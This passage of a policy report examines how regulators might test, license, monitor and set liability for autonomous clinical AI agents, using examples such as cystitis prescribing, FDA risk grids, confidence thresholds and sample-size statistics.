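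| Software tells a woman that her scan shows an early breast cancer | It directs her towards treatment but orders nothing | Severe, since she may have surgery she does not need |

The grid handles the cancer diagnosis better than a rule that forbids only prescribing, because the software would need strong evidence even though it orders nothing. The cystitis case is harder. If the FDA judged the agent by its worst possible error, almost every initial prescription would count as severe, since minor symptoms occasionally hide a dangerous disease. If it judged the agent by its typical error, the rating would barely reflect missed kidney infections. The FDA could avoid both problems by treating kidney infection recognition as a separate function, with its own test and a severe rating.

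Lenz compares the grid to a standard method of risk analysis that combines the probability of harm with its severity. The FDA's version replaces probability with independence, on the reasoning that less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. But an unsupervised agent that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 orders is safer than a supervised agent that makes 1,000 in the same number of orders if reviewers catch only 40% of those errors, because 600 still get through. The grid can help decide how much evidence to demand, but it can't show whether an agent is safe enough to use.

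Developers also can't yet use the grid to work out how much evidence to collect. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said what testing each part would require, or how the grid relates to the agency's three existing classes of medical device.

### Testing software as medicine tests doctors

The FDA is considering tests of competence inspired by the way doctors train, because nobody can test a chat agent on everything a patient might type, just as nobody tests a medical student on every patient she might meet. Developers would test the finished product that patients use, because the company that builds the agent may have changed how the underlying model behaves.

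Testing would start with benchmarks in up to ten areas. For the woman with cystitis, the relevant ones include whether the agent:

- escalates promptly when her answers become more worrying
- asks about other conditions before it settles on a diagnosis
- takes kidney function into account when it chooses a dose
- gives consistent answers when she describes the same symptoms differently
- admits when it is unsure

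The FDA also counts unnecessary escalation as a failure, because it can cause needless care and lead patients to ignore warnings. Developers therefore could not pass by making the agent overly cautious.

The next step after the benchmarks would be what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. The least demanding form is to run the software on past patients' records. In "shadow deployment", the software handles real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. Developers could also test it with actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or run a prospective study, which the FDA might not require for every device. Only a prospective study in which the software's orders take effect can measure how those orders affect patients.

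A system also needs a standard to meet. The FDA suggests either a panel of clinicians who agree on the right answer or "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The median is a reasonable standard for a patient who would otherwise see whichever doctor is available. But half of doctors are better than the median, so a patient who already has a good doctor could get worse care by switching to a system that barely passes.

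Lenz raises a more basic problem. A manufacturer normally sets its pass mark based on what the device is supposed to do, but the FDA paper doesn't explain how to specify that for software whose answers vary. Before anyone can decide whether a cystitis agent has passed, somebody has to specify what it should do when, for example, a patient mentions back pain but blames it on gardening.

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review and so has an interest in the answer, welcomes this. It argues that studies before release can bankrupt a company and that they describe only one version of a product that will soon change. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.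 A good argument for the trade is that some harms are too rare to find in any affordable trial. But patients would bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, so the trade makes sense only if the first release is small and someone finds out what happens to each patient.

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them, and warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be held responsible for the safety of these devices, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.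 American states, not the FDA, license people to practise medicine, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that do a doctor's job.

Formal rules may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but its main guidance came years later. For now, the agency will set policy partly through decisions on individual products. In December 2025, it cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model to talk to patients. According to Innolitics, the treatment plan comes from a fixed protocol, not from the language model.

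### Licensing software

Doctors gain the right to work alone in stages, and two groups of researchers propose the same for clinical software. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that device rules suit software with a single narrow task, while a generative model can do many. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) focuses on systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will outperform doctors who use it, so licensing has supporters on both sides of that question.

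The table draws on two accounts from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | National tests of specified skills | A score at or above the human median on all three steps of the American licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams |
| Supervised practice | A pilot, or "residency", at accredited centres | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases |
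| Scope | Named functions, types of patient and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in a particular setting |
| Renewal | New tests and a report on clinical performance every year | Every one or two years, with monitoring in between |
| Authority | Ideally a federal licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new federal office whose decisions would bind the states |

Under the system of discipline Bressman and colleagues describe, a board could put an AI system on probation, order its developer to fix it, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would publish a record of these actions. Each hospital could set tighter limits, as hospitals do when they decide which operations a surgeon may perform.

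A licence for AI need not include the right to prescribe. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors, where AI might take patient histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. Such a licence would permit less than H.R. 238 and leave the clinic short of prescribers. Bergman also says that only AI with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors. A licence that began with history-taking would have to expand considerably before AI could fill that shortage.

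The examination would probably exclude few of the leading models, which already score above 90% on questions of this type but do noticeably worse on cases. Supervised practice would have to be the main way to separate safe systems from unsafe ones, and its value would depend on how many patients it covered.

The Cicero Institute, the Texas policy group whose model legislation AMA delegates wanted studied, would have states license the companies that run clinical AI. Its proposal, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), sorts systems by how independently they act and by the kind of condition they handle. An agent that diagnosed cystitis and ordered a drug with no clinician involved would need the highest of the three licence levels, and so would one that renewed blood pressure tablets. But software that only suggests possible diagnoses needs no licence unless the condition is critical or urgent,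 even if it speaks directly to patients. A program that told a woman she might have early breast cancer could therefore need no licence, although it would rank high for harm on the FDA's grid.

The model bill also places the burden of proof differently. Bergman's plan requires a company to show that its system is competent before it gets a licence, while Cicero's bill presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk. Regulators must decide within 90 days of a complete application, and new companies could operate for two years under a provisional licence, with state supervision and compulsory insurance. Cicero argues that delay isn't neutral because shortages and long waits already harm patients. That is true, but it doesn't show that a particular untested agent would do less harm than the wait.

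Some of the bill is meant to counter doctors' self-interest. It states that regulation must not protect the income of existing professions. Its summary describes a board that could restrict AI only by a two-thirds vote, but the section creating the board makes it advisory and leaves final decisions to a state official. Other provisions would protect patients, including a right to human review and a ban on steering treatment for profit. The same opening text appears in the *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, an organisation that circulates model bills among conservative state legislators. A state that adopted the bill could call clinical AI a professional service, but the FDA could still regulate the software if it met the federal definition of a device.

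*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025) calls licensing AI "a clever thought experiment". It says that deciding who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise would be difficult in practice. A cystitis agent might run on one company's model, with another company's instructions and a third company's drug database. A licence has to name one of them, and the sensible choice is the company that offers the finished service to patients, since it chose the parts.

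Software also differs from doctors in ways that make a licence less informative. A doctor changes little in the month after an exam, but an update can change an agent overnight. A regulator could deal with this by requiring new tests after each significant change. Examiners can also assume that a person who answers hard questions will manage easy ones, but models sometimes fail at tasks that any student could do. This problem is harder to deal with, because nobody knows in advance which easy tasks to test.

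Discipline is also a problem. When a board suspends a doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients. If it suspended an AI agent with 100,000 patients, no group of clinics could absorb them in a week, so the board might hesitate. Cicero's bill requires companies to have plans for winding down, but a plan would help only if clinicians had already agreed to take the patients.

### How a confidence threshold works

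Whatever the law permits, an agent still needs a way to decide which patients to hand over to a clinician. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests and scores its confidence in each decision. It acts alone on the 700 with the highest scores and escalates the other 300. If 99% of those 700 decisions are right, seven are wrong. If the agent is overconfident and only 95% are right, 35 are wrong.

The company would see the same scores and the same 300 escalations in both cases. It could discover the difference only by checking decisions the agent made alone. If clinicians thoroughly examined 300 of those 700 decisions, they would expect to find about three errors from the first agent and 15 from the second.

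Where to put the threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *L* be the harm of a wrong order, *E* the cost of an escalation and *q* the true probability that the agent is right. If a clinician would get the case right, the agent should act alone only when (1 − *q*)*L* is less than *E*, which means:

*q* > 1 − *E*/*L*

If a wrong order is 50 times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 98%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, as it might be for a clot-dissolving drug, the threshold is 99.9%. The agent's owner pays for escalations, while patients suffer most of the harm from wrong orders, so the owner has a reason to set the threshold too low. This is a reason to have someone other than the AI company choose the threshold, as most surveyed clinicians prefer.

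The formula works only if *q* is accurate. An overconfident agent sometimes still ranks its cases correctly, giving safer ones higher scores. Its developer can then correct the scores, for instance by treating 99% as 95%, and the agent will escalate more patients. If the agent scores its errors as high as its correct decisions, no threshold will separate them, and it shouldn't decide alone.

An agent can also be unsure for different reasons. A case is ambiguous when the available facts fit more than one answer. If the woman has burning and mild back pain, she could have either cystitis and a strained muscle or an early kidney infection. Training the agent on another million patients might not help, because even an expert couldn't tell which from those facts. The remedy is more information, such as her temperature or the findings from a back examination. If the uncertainty is about which of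 several reasonable drugs to use, she and a clinician can choose from a list that shows the agent's estimates for each.

A case is unfamiliar when the agent was trained on few similar patients. For example, the woman may have a transplanted kidney and symptoms that a transplant specialist would find straightforward. The agent's list of options could mislead because its estimates come from patients unlike her. It should pass her information to a suitable clinician without a recommendation, as many of the surveyed prescribers wanted. The developer should then test the agent on transplant patients or exclude them from the service.

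One confidence score can't reliably tell these situations apart. An agent may assign high confidence to the transplant patient's case because her symptoms resemble those of thousands of women without transplants. A service therefore also needs to check whether each patient resembles the people it tested the agent on, and to always exclude certain groups, such as transplant patients. None of these measures would catch a false answer that makes a case look familiar and clear-cut.

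### How many cases are enough?

If an agent seriously harms a proportion *r* of patients, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* patients is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When no serious harm is seen, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, this value is very close to 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious harm | Highest rate of serious harm not ruled out |
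|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 (Legion's first stage, or one group of Doctronic's drugs) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (the first two stages at Legion) | 0.24%, or about 1 in 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

After 250 clean cases, an agent's true harm rate could still be above 1%. It could seriously harm as many as 12 of its next 1,000 patients, and that would still be consistent with its earlier record. The true rate is probably much lower, especially for vitamin D or acne cream, but we believe that because of what we know about the drugs, not because of the 250 cases.

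The figures in the table are also optimistic. They count only cases in which the agent's decision took effect, so a renewal that a doctor could have stopped is little evidence of how much harm the agent would cause alone. They also hold only if every patient is followed up, the patients resemble those who will use the service later, and the agent stays the same. Without follow-up, a woman who went to another hospital with a kidney infection would be counted as a success. If one patient in the series suffers serious harm, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

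Comparing the agent directly with doctors can be just as demanding. Suppose ordinary care seriously harms two patients in 1,000 and the agent harms one. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Researchers can get useful evidence sooner by counting dangerous errors, which are more common than the injuries they cause. If one in 50 dangerous errors led to serious harm, the company could show a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 by showing an error rate below 1 in 200, which takes about 600 cases without a dangerous error. Clinicians could check that many carefully, and shadow deployment would let them do it before any patient took a drug on the agent's orders. This method depends heavily on the one-in-50 figure. If the real figure were one in five, the same 600 cases would show only that the harm rate was below 1 in 1,000.

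No company will collect 30,000 cases before its AI treats its first patient without a clinician. A regulator could instead let the AI treat more patients as the evidence grows, so that a bad agent would be caught while it still had few patients. The regulator could also require less evidence where the worst likely harm is minor, as it is for an acne cream compared with a blood thinner. We would learn almost nothing about how safely an AI renews one of those drugs from 30,000 safe renewals of the other.

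### What else should count?

A regulator needs to know whether patients get better, as well as whether doctors agree with the agent. For cystitis, it could measure how soon symptoms clear and how many women go to hospital with a kidney infection within two weeks. For prescription renewals, it could look at blood pressure, gaps in supply and side effects. Cancer diagnoses are harder to assess, because years may pass before anyone knows whether a woman needed her operation. Agreement with a panel of specialists may be the best early evidence there, which is a reason to move more slowly.

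These results mean little unless they are compared with the care patients would actually get. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with symptoms of cystitis, 600 can see a clinician the same day and 400 would wait a week without treatment. The assumed rates of serious harm are three per 1,000 for women who see a clinician promptly, five per 1,000 for those who use the agent, and 15 per 1,000 for those who wait.

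| Arrangement | Expected serious harms among the 1,000 women |
|---|---|
| No agent | 7.8 |
| The agent treats everyone | 5.0 |
| The agent treats only the 400 who would have waited | 3.8 |

Here the agent is worse than a clinician but better than the existing service, and it does the most good if it treats only the women who can't get prompt care. A rule requiring it to match doctors would ban it and leave more women injured, but requiring it only to improve on the average would let it replace clinicians who do better.

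Comparing an AI agent with no care at all could justify a poor agent indefinitely in places that governments have neglected, and the agent's presence might remove the pressure to hire anyone. A regulator should therefore also compare the agent with other ways to fill the gap at similar cost, such as letting pharmacists treat cystitis.

Even with evidence that a system is safe, regulators still have to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. Bressman and colleagues propose that the supervising clinician and the institution be liable when a system has a restricted licence or does high-risk work, and that liability move to the developer as the system becomes more independent. This matches liability to control better than always holding the clinician liable. But an autonomous system used for high-risk work would fall under both parts of the scheme, so a regulator should name the liable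 party in each licence.

Cicero's bill requires insurance but limits damages for pain and other non-financial losses while a company has a provisional licence. The limit would apply when least is known about the agent's safety. It would also most affect patients with little income to lose, such as retired people, because these damages can make up most of their claims. If a state wants to encourage new companies, it could subsidise their insurance instead of limiting patients' compensation.

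Finally, a regulator should decide before launch what would make it withdraw permission. Suppose it accepts a serious harm rate of 1 in 10,000, and an agent treats 10,000 patients a month. The regulator should then expect an average of one serious harm a month. Four or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of months, so four in a month would be a reasonable point to pause the agent. If an update raised the true rate to 5 in 10,000, this rule would stop the agent in the first month about 73% of the time. A smaller service could take years to show the same signal, so it would also need to pause after a rise in dangerous errors or a failed test. The company should have to show what went wrong and test the fix before the agent treats patients without a clinician again.
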